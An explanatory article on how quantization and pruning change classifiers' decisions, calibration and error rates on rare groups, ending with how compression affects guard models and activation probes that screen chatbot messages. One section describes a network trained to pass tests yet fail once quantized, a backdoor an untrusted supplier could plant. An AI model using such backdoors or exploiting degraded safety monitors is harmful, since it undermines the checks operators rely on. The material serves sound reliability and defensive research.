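In the largest experiment, Kiseleva trained a compact convolutional network on all of CIFAR-10 three times, from different random starting points. Rounding the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of the decisions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so about 530 decisions changed, with a net loss of 29 correct ones.

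About 490 of the 530 flips occurred in Kiseleva's boundary band, the 20% of test images on which the reference model's top two logits are closest together. Within this band, 24.5% of the decisions changed.

Coarser rounding also changes decisions on images with wide margins. Kiseleva tested a smaller network, trained on part of CIFAR-10, at several bit-widths. The last column of this table can be calculated from the two before it, because the band always contains a fifth of the images.

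| Weight bits | Flips, all images | Flips, boundary band | Band's share of all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | over 99% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

Before compression, the larger network classified 70% of the test images correctly and the smaller one little more than half, while strong networks exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. A weak classifier has more near ties between classes, so a better one would probably show fewer flips at the same bit-width.

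Kiseleva also looked at inputs between and beyond the test images. The method takes a flat two-dimensional slice through the space of all possible images, lays a grid over it and classifies every grid point. Cells whose corners fall into different classes make up the decision boundary. The Jaccard distance then compares the boundaries of the two models:

distance = 1 − (cells in both boundaries) / (cells in at least one boundary)

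For the small digit network, 8-bit weights changed no test decisions, but the Jaccard distance between the original and quantized decision boundaries was 0.428. If each boundary had 100 cells, the two would share about 73. At 4 bits the distance was 0.970, or about 6 shared cells in 100. Accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.3%, and 0.2% of test decisions changed, compared with decisions at 9.5% of the grid points.

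These distances exaggerate the practical damage. A boundary one cell wide can lose nearly all its overlap by moving a single cell, and many points on such a slice look nothing like a real digit. The distance is more useful as a warning that the compressed model may behave differently on inputs outside the test set. The largest rearrangements Kiseleva examined were also at points where three classes meet, which an alarm with two outcomes doesn't have.

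### A rule for choosing the bit-width

Kiseleva turned the measurements into a selection rule. Engineers quantize the model at several bit-widths and run each version on a sample kept apart from the test images. They then choose the smallest bit-width that stays within limits on five quantities:

- the loss of accuracy
- the flip rate
- the distance that the boundary moves, relative to how far a typical image lies from it
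- the change in the boundary's direction
- the Jaccard distance, where preserving the boundary is a requirement

If every version breaks a limit, the procedure returns the one that comes closest to meeting them all. The engineers can then relax the limits, try another quantization method or accept the change. The next table compares this procedure with a simpler one that limits only accuracy loss and flips. The flip rates come from test images that neither procedure had used.

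| Images | Simpler rule | Flips | Boundary-aware rule | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit set | 4 bits | 0.94% | 8 bits | 0.22% |
| MNIST | 3 bits | 3.5% | 4 bits | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 bits | 6.8% | 5 bits | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (part) | 6 bits | 3.7% | 8 bits | 0.8% |

The boundary-aware rule always chose more bits, and more bits reduce flips whichever rule chooses them. A simpler rule with a tighter limit on flips might have made the same choices. The boundary measurements also predicted flips on new images, which is better evidence for them. On the first three collections, the boundary's relative movement in the selection sample correlated with the flip rate on the test images at 0.94 to 0.98.

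On CIFAR-10, no bit-width passed the boundary-aware limits when Kiseleva also rounded the activations. Networks given quantization-aware training failed too, even with a training term that pushed their logits toward the reference model's. The simpler rule accepted a 4-bit version trained this way, although it changed 16.7% of the decisions. Retraining can therefore preserve accuracy while producing a classifier to which the old safety evidence applies only loosely.

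Kiseleva also tried choosing how to round each weight to protect the boundary. At 4 bits, this reduced the Jaccard distance only from 0.457 to 0.435 and somewhat lowered accuracy.

### Predicting flips from changes in the scores

If quantization adds bell-shaped noise to a margin, the chance of a flip depends only on the margin's size relative to the noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests the formula

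chance of a flip = Q(margin / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Q is the tail share used earlier for false-positive rates. The chance is 16% for a margin of one σ and 2.3% for a margin of two. The tests used reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9 to 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula predicted somewhat more flips than occurred.

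Blagojevich and Sunderland found a similar concentration in their smaller model, which has 9 billion weights. The 16-bit reference gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86 to 100% of the flips, depending on the compressed version. NVFP4 still changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions for which the reference gave its top option a probability of at least 0.9.

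In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) fitted the straight line from the previous section to the margins of Laya, a text classifier with 421 million weights that chooses among named options. Rounding the weights left the slope between 0.95 and 1.01. The standard deviation of the noise grew from 0.14 at 8 bits to 1.30 at 4 bits and 2.47 at 3 bits, and a downward shift also appeared. For every bit-width, the fit predicted the flip rate on held-out items to within about 1.3 percentage points. It failed for layer removal. With Laya's top four layers removed, it predicted a flip rate of 7.6%, but the actual rate was only 0.4%.

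Felicio looked for a way to estimate the flip rate, the share of decisions that change, from the predicted probabilities alone. The study covers 802 copies of 19 language models, compressed or perturbed using nine methods, including quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. A model's decision is the token, or word fragment, that it gives the highest probability. Felicio compared the flip rate with the total variation, which for one prediction is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For example, if the probabilities of two options go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.48 and 0.52, the total variation is 0.07 and the decision flips.

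Averaged over many predictions, the flip rate was almost equal to the total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 usually meant about 3% of decisions had changed.

Reports on compression more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is harder to convert into flips. For small changes, it grows with the square of their size, so halving every change divides the KL divergence by four but only halves the flips. Quantization-aware training reduced the divergence to 29–57% of its value under post-training quantization, but reduced flips only to 55–77%. A few large changes can also dominate the KL average over tokens. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with more flips had the better KL score in 11% of the pairs and the better total variation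 score in 1%.

The near-equality is an empirical finding, since mathematically there could have been several times more flips than Felicio observed. When Khan and Tiwari tested it on Laya, the ratio for weight rounding was 0.92 on questions like those in training, but 1.83 on unfamiliar questions with many near ties. For layer removal, it was only 0.07 on the familiar questions, because the probabilities shifted a lot without changing which option came first. In Felicio's language models, by contrast, layer removal behaved much like the other kinds of compression. Laya may differ because the part that scores the options sits directly above the removed layers and had never received output from lower ones.

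A count of flips also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Felicio compared two pruning methods that had nearly the same flip rate on one model. On a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other.

### The same bit-width can give very different results

Bit-width alone is a poor guide to how many decisions will change. In Laya, 4-bit weights changed 76% of decisions when each weight matrix had a single scale, 9.6% with one scale per output channel, and 5.5% with one scale per group of 32 weights.

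Even 8-bit quantization can change many decisions. When Khan and Tiwari applied a standard form of dynamic quantization, which rounds the activations as well as the weights, 30% of the decisions changed and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 67.5%. When they left one type of layer unquantized, only 2.9% of the decisions changed. They suspect that a few very large activations entering that layer caused the damage, but they did not inspect those activations.

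The choice of test questions also matters. Khan and Tiwari used 1,221 synthetic items of the kinds Laya had been trained on, along with 800 questions from public benchmarks.

| Change to Laya | Flips, familiar items | Flips, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, scale per channel | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 6-bit weights, scale per 32 weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights, scale per 32 weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
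| Top 6 of 28 layers removed | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Most of the gap comes from questions where the top two options scored almost equally. They were within 1 logit of each other on 59% of the benchmark questions but only 4% of the familiar items. The benchmarks are an extreme test, since the uncompressed Laya answered only 37% of the questions correctly and guessing gives 25%. Still, a flip rate measured on easy, familiar inputs can be several times too low for harder ones.

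### Flips without compression

When engineers compare a reference model with its compressed version, they often run the two on different software or hardware. Different programs add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding can then change the logits slightly. Engineers need to know how many decisions would flip without compression to work out how many flips compression causes.

Blagojevich and Sunderland counted how many decisions changed on 2,400 questions. With the 16-bit models, restarting the same program changed at most 4 decisions. Switching programs, processing questions in batches of eight or using a different routine for one type of layer changed 6 to 16 decisions (up to 0.67%). Quantizing the models without switching programs changed 21 to 51 decisions at 8 bits and 84 to 139 at 4 bits. The 4-bit NVFP4 version also varied more between restarts than the 16-bit models, with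 up to 22 decisions changing.

Khan and Tiwari found no such noise. They reran the uncompressed Laya with other batch sizes and in reverse order, and none of the 2,294 decisions changed. Moving it from a GPU to a CPU changed none of the 1,494 decisions they checked. Number formats probably explain much of the difference from the other study. The uncompressed Laya ran in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas 16-bit logits are rounded much more coarsely. Felicio found that the top two tokens were exactly tied in 0.15 to 6.2% of predictions made with 16-bit logits, and a tiny numerical change can determine which of two tied tokens is chosen.

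The effects of software and quantization don't simply add up. In the 9-billion-weight model, FP8 changed 51 decisions relative to a reference run in the same program, but 47 relative to a reference run in a different one. The same problem arises for the camera network if its reference runs on a graphics card and its compressed version runs on the train's chip. Engineers can measure the effects of quantization and hardware separately by simulating the quantized network on the graphics card.

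### Effects on confidence

Compression can also change a model's confidence without flipping any decision. The usual measure of probability calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a group of 100 predictions has an average confidence of 90% and 75 are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

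Xia and colleagues argue that poor calibration can help accuracy survive quantization. Suppose rounding flips some predictions that had a confidence of 60%. In a well-calibrated network 60% of them were right, but in an overconfident one perhaps only 40% were, so flipping them lowers accuracy less. The overconfident network also gives higher confidence to predictions that are usually right, so small errors don't flip them.

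Their measurements fit this account. As rounding became coarser, the loss of accuracy per changed prediction grew faster in a fairly well-calibrated network than in a very overconfident one. The two networks also differed in design and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of confidence. The protection applies to accuracy rather than to individual decisions, many of which changed in both networks. Xia and colleagues point out a dilemma for designers, because training a network to give better-calibrated probabilities might make its accuracy more fragile under quantization.

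Studies of pruning disagree about whether it harms calibration. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned CIFAR-10 image classifiers by up to 70%. Removing individual weights lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) at every pruning level. Removing whole filters or channels lowered the ECE or left it similar up to about 40 or 50% pruning, and the ECE did not rise much at higher levels. Blur, noise and simulated bad weather raised the ECE several-fold, but pruning did not make this increase worse.

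In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, from five language models. Removing up to eight usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. But the expected calibration error (ECE) often rose, and it sometimes varied widely while accuracy stayed steady. The Qwen models, however, became better calibrated on tasks that asked whether a text was positive or negative.

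The change was larger in Laya, where removing the top seven layers flipped about 1% of the decisions on the synthetic items but cut average confidence from 92% to 35% and raised the ECE from 5.8% to 52%. Weight rounding had little effect by comparison. At 4 bits, with one scale per 32 weights, the ECE was 5.4%.

Retraining is one likely reason for the disagreement. Mitra and colleagues retrained each pruned network for 40 passes through the data, which may have restored its confidence. Tropeano and colleagues tested their models as they removed each layer, without retraining, and Khan and Tiwari's figures for Laya also come from a model that was not retrained.

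The effect on calibration also depends on how well calibrated the original model was, because lowering the confidence of an overconfident model can improve its calibration. On the public benchmarks, the uncompressed Laya averaged 57% confidence but was right only 37% of the time, and removing six layers lowered its ECE from 20.0% to 7.5%. On the synthetic items, where the original confidence was much closer to the accuracy, the same removal raised the ECE from 5.9% to 39.2%. A lower ECE is therefore not evidence that scores have stayed where they were relative to a threshold.

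Much of the damage in Laya was a change in the scale of the logits. Khan and Tiwari used labels to choose a single constant, about 0.24, and divided all the logits of the model with six fewer layers by it, which made them roughly four times larger. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the synthetic items from 39.2% to 2.8% without changing the top option for any item. Choosing the constant to match the uncompressed model's probabilities, which requires no labels, gave an ECE of 3.6%. The correction worked less well on a set of questions with unfamiliar options, where the ECE was 14.8% with the labelled method and 7.1% with the unlabelled one.

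### Decisions at a fixed threshold

The flip rates above measure how often the top-ranked option changes. They don't give the false-positive rate of an alarm with a preset threshold, which depends on the benign inputs that score near that threshold.

When small random errors raise and lower scores equally often, the number of flips is roughly the density of scores at the threshold times the average size of the error. In the example test, 500 clear images scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and 80 scored between 0.80 and 0.90. If the scores are spread evenly within each interval, errors averaging 0.01 push about 12 clear images above the threshold and 4 below it. The flip rate among clear images is only 0.016%, far below those in the tables above, but false alarms rise by 8%, from 100 to 108.

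In one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, which comes close to detection, the model must sort requests to an assistant into 150 categories or recognize that a request fits none of them. In the 9-billion-weight model, FP8 lowered the detection rate for these out-of-scope requests by 0.66 percentage points, while accuracy on the other requests held steady. The 4-bit versions changed the decision on 2.0 to 2.6% of the out-of-scope requests and 0.2% of the others, but the changes went in both directions and the detection rate did not measurably fall. Here too, the model simply chose its top-ranked option, so the test had no threshold.

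Khan and Tiwari applied a fixed threshold to a shortened version of Laya. The shortened model answered a question itself if its top probability reached 0.36 and otherwise passed the question to the full 28-layer model. They chose this value on familiar items to keep changed answers at or below 1%. Judging from the average number of layers used, about 62% of familiar items reached the threshold. Almost none of the questions with unfamiliar options reached it, although the two models' top options differed on only 2.2% of those questions. An alarm that used the same threshold would almost never have sounded on them.

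## Do rare and hazardous inputs suffer more than the average?

Overall accuracy weights each kind of input by its share of the test set, so a large loss on a rare kind hardly affects it. Suppose engineers test the camera network on 100,000 images, 500 of which show a person lying between the rails. The reference model misses 50 of these people and the compressed model misses 150, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the 100 extra errors lower overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage point.

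The miss rate for all obstacles would show more of the damage, but it is also an average. If the test set contains 5,000 obstacles of all kinds, the 100 extra misses raise that rate by only 2 percentage points.

Compression may also change predictions on rare inputs more easily. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace pruning's unequal effects on groups of inputs to differences in the groups' distance from the decision boundary and in the size of their gradients. The size of a group's gradient measures how steeply its loss (its training error) changes when the weights change.

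An idealized case shows how rarity could affect a group's gradient. At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients, weighted by their shares of the data, add up to zero. If two groups make up 0.5% and 99.5% of the data, the small group's gradient is 199 times as large as the large group's, unless both are zero. A slight change to the model's weights then changes the small group's loss about 199 times as much as the large group's, whether up or down.

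### Which images do pruned networks get wrong?

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of these effects. It used CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). Networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some images even without compression, so the study compared groups of 30 networks, one group for each type and level of compression. Some networks were pruned gradually during training, and others were quantized after training, with no retraining.

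For each ImageNet category, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Categories affected | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
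| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integer, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integer, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The significance test has a 5% error rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 categories would look affected even if compression did nothing. The 16-bit result is close to that number. Among the affected categories, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

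The severity of compression seems to matter at least as much as the method. Hooker and colleagues conclude that reducing the precision of weights harms networks less than removing them, and they suggest quantization for sensitive tasks. But their main comparison is between 8-bit quantization and removing 90% of the weights, which lowered overall accuracy far more. Pruning 30% of the weights affected fewer categories than fixed-point quantization (68 against 119), though both gave the same overall accuracy of 76.46%.

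The last column counts pruning-identified exemplars, which are images where the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 uncompressed ones. Finding them doesn't require correct labels. At 90% pruning, they made up about 10% of the 50,000 test images. Converting to 16 bits barely changes a network's outputs but still produced 2,019 exemplars, so roughly that many in each row probably reflect differences between separately trained networks.

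Exemplars are difficult even for uncompressed networks, which correctly classified 40% of those found at 90% pruning, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44% of exemplars required a choice between very similar categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of exemplars and 9% of other images, so some of the apparent harm is disagreement with a bad label.

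### Miss rates and false-positive rates by group

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, a 2020 follow-up by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, gives error rates for separate groups of people. The task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA portraits. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. The table compares uncompressed networks with networks that had 95% of their weights removed, averaged over ten networks of each kind.

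| Group | False-positive rate before | After | Miss rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% | 3.08% | 22.0% | 29.6% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Young men | 0.81% | 0.86% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Older men | 1.12% | 2.25% | 66.9% | 71.5% |

Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, but the overall miss rate rose by 7.5 points. The false-positive rate doubled for older men and hardly changed for young men.

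Whether the rarer group suffered more depends on the measure. The false-positive rate rose by half among men and by 6% among women, in relative terms, but the miss rate rose by 5.3 percentage points among men and 7.7 among women. The uncompressed networks already missed most blond men, so compression had fewer correct detections to remove in that group.

### Rare findings in medical images

Most findings on chest X-rays are rare, and missing one can be dangerous. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 networks on each of two collections, which contained 112,120 and 257,018 X-rays and had about 20 possible labels each. After training, they set increasing shares of the smallest weights to zero. They measured average precision, which summarizes, across all thresholds, the share of flagged images that show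 the finding.

Mean average precision across all findings did not fall significantly until pruning reached 65% in one collection and 60% in the other. Performance on rare findings usually fell sooner and further. The rank correlation between a finding's frequency in training and the pruning level at which it lost a fifth of its average precision was 0.61 in the first collection and 0.93 in the second.

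Holste and colleagues also identified the 5% of test images on which the predictions of the uncompressed and 90%-pruned networks agreed least. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest. Radiologists rated a sample of these images as somewhat harder to diagnose, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The miss rate at a particular threshold can be much worse than a threshold-free measure suggests. *Performance Analysis of Post-Training Quantization for CNN-based Conjunctival Pallor Anemia Detection* (2025) reports results for a network that detects anemia from photographs of the eye. The 8-bit version detected 75% of anemia cases and the 4-bit version detected 1%, even though the 4-bit version's AUROC was 0.64, still better than chance.

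A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading. *FairQuant* (2026) compares groups within a set of medical images. Rounding a ResNet-18 to 4 bits lowered its average accuracy from 50.6% to 23.4%, and accuracy in the worst-served group from 44.1% to 19.0%. The gap narrowed from 12.9 to 8.9 points because accuracy fell sharply in every group.

### Single classes under quantization

Compression can also affect classes unequally when none of them is rare in the test data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, quantized networks 50 times with different random samples of the data used to set quantization ranges. Going from 8 to 6 bits lowered MobileNetV2's average accuracy on ImageNet from 72.0% to 70.2%. Accuracy on one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6%, while accuracy on another rose from 62.0% to 65.7%.

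Each ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so the larger fall amounts to about four images. CIFAR-10 provides firmer evidence because it has 1,000 test images per class. There, going from 6 to 4 bits lowered a small network's average accuracy from 90.7% to 88.0%. Its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.4% on one class and rose from 92.1% to 94.2% on another.

### Noise, fog and unfamiliar cameras

A camera on a train also operates in conditions that are rare in its test data, such as fog or a failing sensor. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tested pruned ImageNet networks on artificially damaged photographs. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on ordinary images and 5 points on images with altered brightness. On images with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, accuracy fell by 17 points, from 42% to 25%.

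Quantization has a less consistent effect. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO12, an object-detection network. In the second-largest size, light noise lowered mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, by 12.0% without compression and by 18.4% with static 8-bit quantization. Blur usually harmed the two versions about equally.

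In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues compared eight networks with their quantized versions on ordinary test sets and on 42 altered or newly collected ones. In 82% of the comparisons, quantization changed more decisions on the altered or new set than on the ordinary one. For one small digit classifier, 8-bit quantization changed 14 of 10,000 decisions on ordinary images and 542 on images with added fog. Accuracy on the foggy images rose by 0.8 points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

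Compression can reduce accuracy more on ordinary images than on unusual ones. When compressed to 8 bits, a network that identified animals in wildlife-camera images lost 19.0 points of accuracy on images from familiar cameras and 10.9 points on images from new ones. A different network for the same task lost no accuracy on images from familiar cameras, although 4% of its decisions changed.

Some changes may go unnoticed until the network runs on its real hardware. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman et al., 2024) recounts a case from an earlier interview study in which an object detector's outputs began to jitter after quantization. The developers discovered this only during a demonstration on the device.

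### A network trained to fail when quantized

In *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, Frank and Ardis (2025) deliberately looked for the worst case. They studied a form of dynamic quantization in which a small second network, called the policy, sets the number of bits used for each layer's activations separately for each image. The total number of bits was fixed, so the policy could not cause damage simply by using very few bits everywhere.

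The researchers trained the classifier and the policy together. One part of the training objective kept the unquantized classifier's answers close to the original ones, and another rewarded wrong answers after quantization. For comparison, they trained other pairs to keep the right answers. They searched over both networks and policies, and tested on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

Several of the damaging pairs lost 10 to 65 points of accuracy, while most of the protective pairs lost less than 2. The search did not always succeed, as two attempts on one network design with a budget of about 8 bits per layer produced losses of less than half a point. The table shows how three versions of a ResNet-18 performed under different policies, with an average of 6.5 bits per layer.

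| ResNet-18 version | Unquantized accuracy | Damaging policy | Protective policy | Random bit-widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Trained to fail | 88.1% | 63.7% | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| Trained to withstand quantization | 88.2% | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.1% |

The experiment shows that two networks with nearly equal accuracy before quantization can differ by 24 points after it, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen by accident. The ordinary network lost at most 0.4 points, even under the policy that severely degraded the other network, though the table covers only one design and one data set.

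The result matters more when engineers buy a network from a supplier they don't fully trust. The supplier could train a network to pass every test of the reference model but fail once the buyer quantized it. The supplier would need to control or predict the quantization, because the damage depended heavily on the matching policy. With random bit-widths, the loss was 5.6 points.

### Can careful compression prevent the harm?

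Better training removes much of the disparity that early pruning studies found. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to the CelebA portraits, training for longer and removing the smallest weights in the whole network instead of the same share from every layer. Networks trained to recognize 40 facial traits at once reached 91.3% accuracy with 95% of their weights removed, compared with 90.4% for the uncompressed networks.

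Iofinova and colleagues measured "bias amplification", which is how far a network's predictions exaggerate links between traits and groups. For example, if men are 60% of the people with a trait but 65% of those the network predicts have it, the bias amplification is 0.05. It rose only slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and more clearly above 95%. Choosing a new threshold for each trait almost eliminated it at up to 90% pruning.

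However, bias amplification doesn't directly measure a general tendency to miss rare traits, and that tendency did worsen. For every 100 actual cases of a trait's rarer value, the uncompressed networks predicted that value about 90 times, and networks with 99.5% of their weights removed predicted it about 81 times. The pruned networks' probability calibration improved at the same time.

Quantization-aware training often helps too. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) describes an 8-bit detector that made nearly as many correct detections and correct passes as its 32-bit version, with no systematic shift toward either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy change was the same or smaller with such training in 10 of 12 comparisons. Retraining on images where the original and quantized models disagreed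 was less useful because it created new disagreements.

The benefit of better range-setting data is less certain. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) found that the choice of natural images has little effect on average accuracy, but Yuan and colleagues found larger effects on individual classes. Increasing the sample from 32 to 1,024 images did little to stabilize accuracy on those classes, and giving one class half the sample did not reliably improve its accuracy.

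The rule for setting the ranges mattered far more. On CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, average accuracy was 79.6% when the ranges were set by the smallest and largest activations, and 88.1% when they were chosen to minimize the squared error. For one class, the accuracies were 64.9% and 88.8%.

Karimov and colleagues added noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded images to the range-setting data, which changed little in most cases. In their main comparison, the largest network lost a smaller percentage of its precision under every degradation, but the new data had also lowered its precision on clean images. Its precision on degraded images rose only under the stronger noise, from about 0.34 to 0.36, and barely changed under light noise, medium blur and the mixture of degradations.

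Mild compression is the simplest protection, and the evidence for 16-bit floating point is good. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports that converting a brain-tumor classifier to 16 bits did not lower the precision or detection rate for any of its four classes, although the test covered only 573 images.

The effect of 8-bit quantization depends on the network. The ResNet-18 in *FairQuant* lost only 0.1 points, both on average and in its worst-served group. But *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) reports that full 8-bit conversion lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%. The related Wide ResNet-50 lost 1 to 2 points of accuracy, but its AUROC fell by 0.08, the largest drop among the four networks tested.

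Engineers can also protect particular groups directly. *Balancing Act* (2023) measures how much accuracy each group loses between the uncompressed and pruned networks, and limits the differences between these losses during pruning. *FairQuant* varies the number of bits within the network to protect group accuracy. For one network, uniform 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy in the worst-served group from 50% to 2%, while the *FairQuant* version, averaging 4.1 bits, kept it at 48%. These methods need labelled examples of each group, so they can't be relied on to protect against hazards that the engineers haven't thought to label.

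## What happens to the classifiers that screen language models?

Companies that run chatbots screen messages for harmful content, such as requests for help building a weapon. A false positive blocks a harmless message, and a miss lets a harmful one through.

Many companies use a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Another option is an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes the chat model's activations as input. Engineers can compress a guard model the same way they compress the camera network. A probe is too small to need compression, but compressing the chat model changes the probe's input. Chat models also refuse many harmful requests by themselves, and compression can change those decisions too.

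### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model's answer begins with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn this answer into a score by applying softmax to the logits of those two words. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

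Software that picks the more likely word has a threshold of 0.5, where u and s are equal. If compression raises u by 0.2 and lowers s by 0.2, the score of a borderline message rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

Liu and colleagues tested nine uncompressed guard models on 12 public data sets and found them overconfident. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two widely used models, most predictions had confidence above 90%. Few scores were close to 0.5, so small logit errors should flip few decisions at that threshold. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might raise the threshold to 0.99, which corresponds to a logit difference of 4.6. More messages probably score near that value, so the same errors could flip more decisions.

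### A guard model small enough for a phone

In 2024, Meta released a heavily compressed guard model, which Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues describe in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024). They built it from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model. They cut the number of layers from 16 to 12 by removing those that changed their input least. They also cut the inner neurons in each remaining layer from 8,192 to 6,400, judging each neuron by its average squared activation.

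The developers then used quantization-aware training with 4-bit weights, one scale per 256 weights, and 8-bit activations with dynamic ranges. They also used 4 bits for the table that converts input tokens into numbers, but simply rounded its values. Finally, they reduced the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to 20, because a guard model needs only a few words for its answers. The finished model takes up 0.44 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B.

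The table compares the two models on Meta's internal test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

| Language | F1, uncompressed | F1, compressed | False-positive rate, uncompressed | False-positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
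| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The compressed guard's better English scores may come from its training rather than from compression. Fedorov and colleagues trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger guard model with 8 billion weights, a technique known as distillation. They name this teacher as Llama Guard 2 in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training, which is more than the compressed model's 0.5-point lead in English. They don't report distilling the uncompressed model. Isolating the effect of compression would require a comparison with an uncompressed guard distilled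 from the same teacher.

Llama Guard 3-1B is also not a reference model in the sense used for the camera network, because Meta trained the two guards separately to recognize harmful content, although both started from Llama 3.2 1B. There is little reason to expect a threshold chosen for one to suit the other.

When Fedorov and colleagues compressed their guard model, its false-positive rate rose in six of the eight languages other than English and stayed the same in two. Out of 100,000 harmless messages in French, the compressed model would flag about 7,200 instead of 1,200. They write that the compressed model has a better F1 and false-positive rate in English and five of the other languages, but their figures don't support the claim about false positives.

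In German, F1 hardly changed although the false-positive rate more than doubled. More false positives lower F1, so the compressed guard must have caught more harmful messages to offset them, unless more than about 90% of the German test messages were harmful. The same reasoning applies to Portuguese and Vietnamese, where F1 and the false-positive rate both rose. In these three languages, the compressed guard has a different operating point, with more true and false alarms, which F1 alone would not reveal.

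Results on an internal test set may also not carry over to other text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B with human labels on 90 answers that small language models gave to harmful requests. Llama Guard caught 57% of the harmful answers, and only 49% of the answers it flagged were harmful. With so few answers, both figures are uncertain by more than 15 percentage points in either direction.

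### A probe on top of a compressed model

A probe multiplies each activation in one layer of the chat model by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. If compression changes the activations by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. These terms can cancel, as rounding errors in a kernel can, and whatever remains shifts the scores, stretches them or adds noise.

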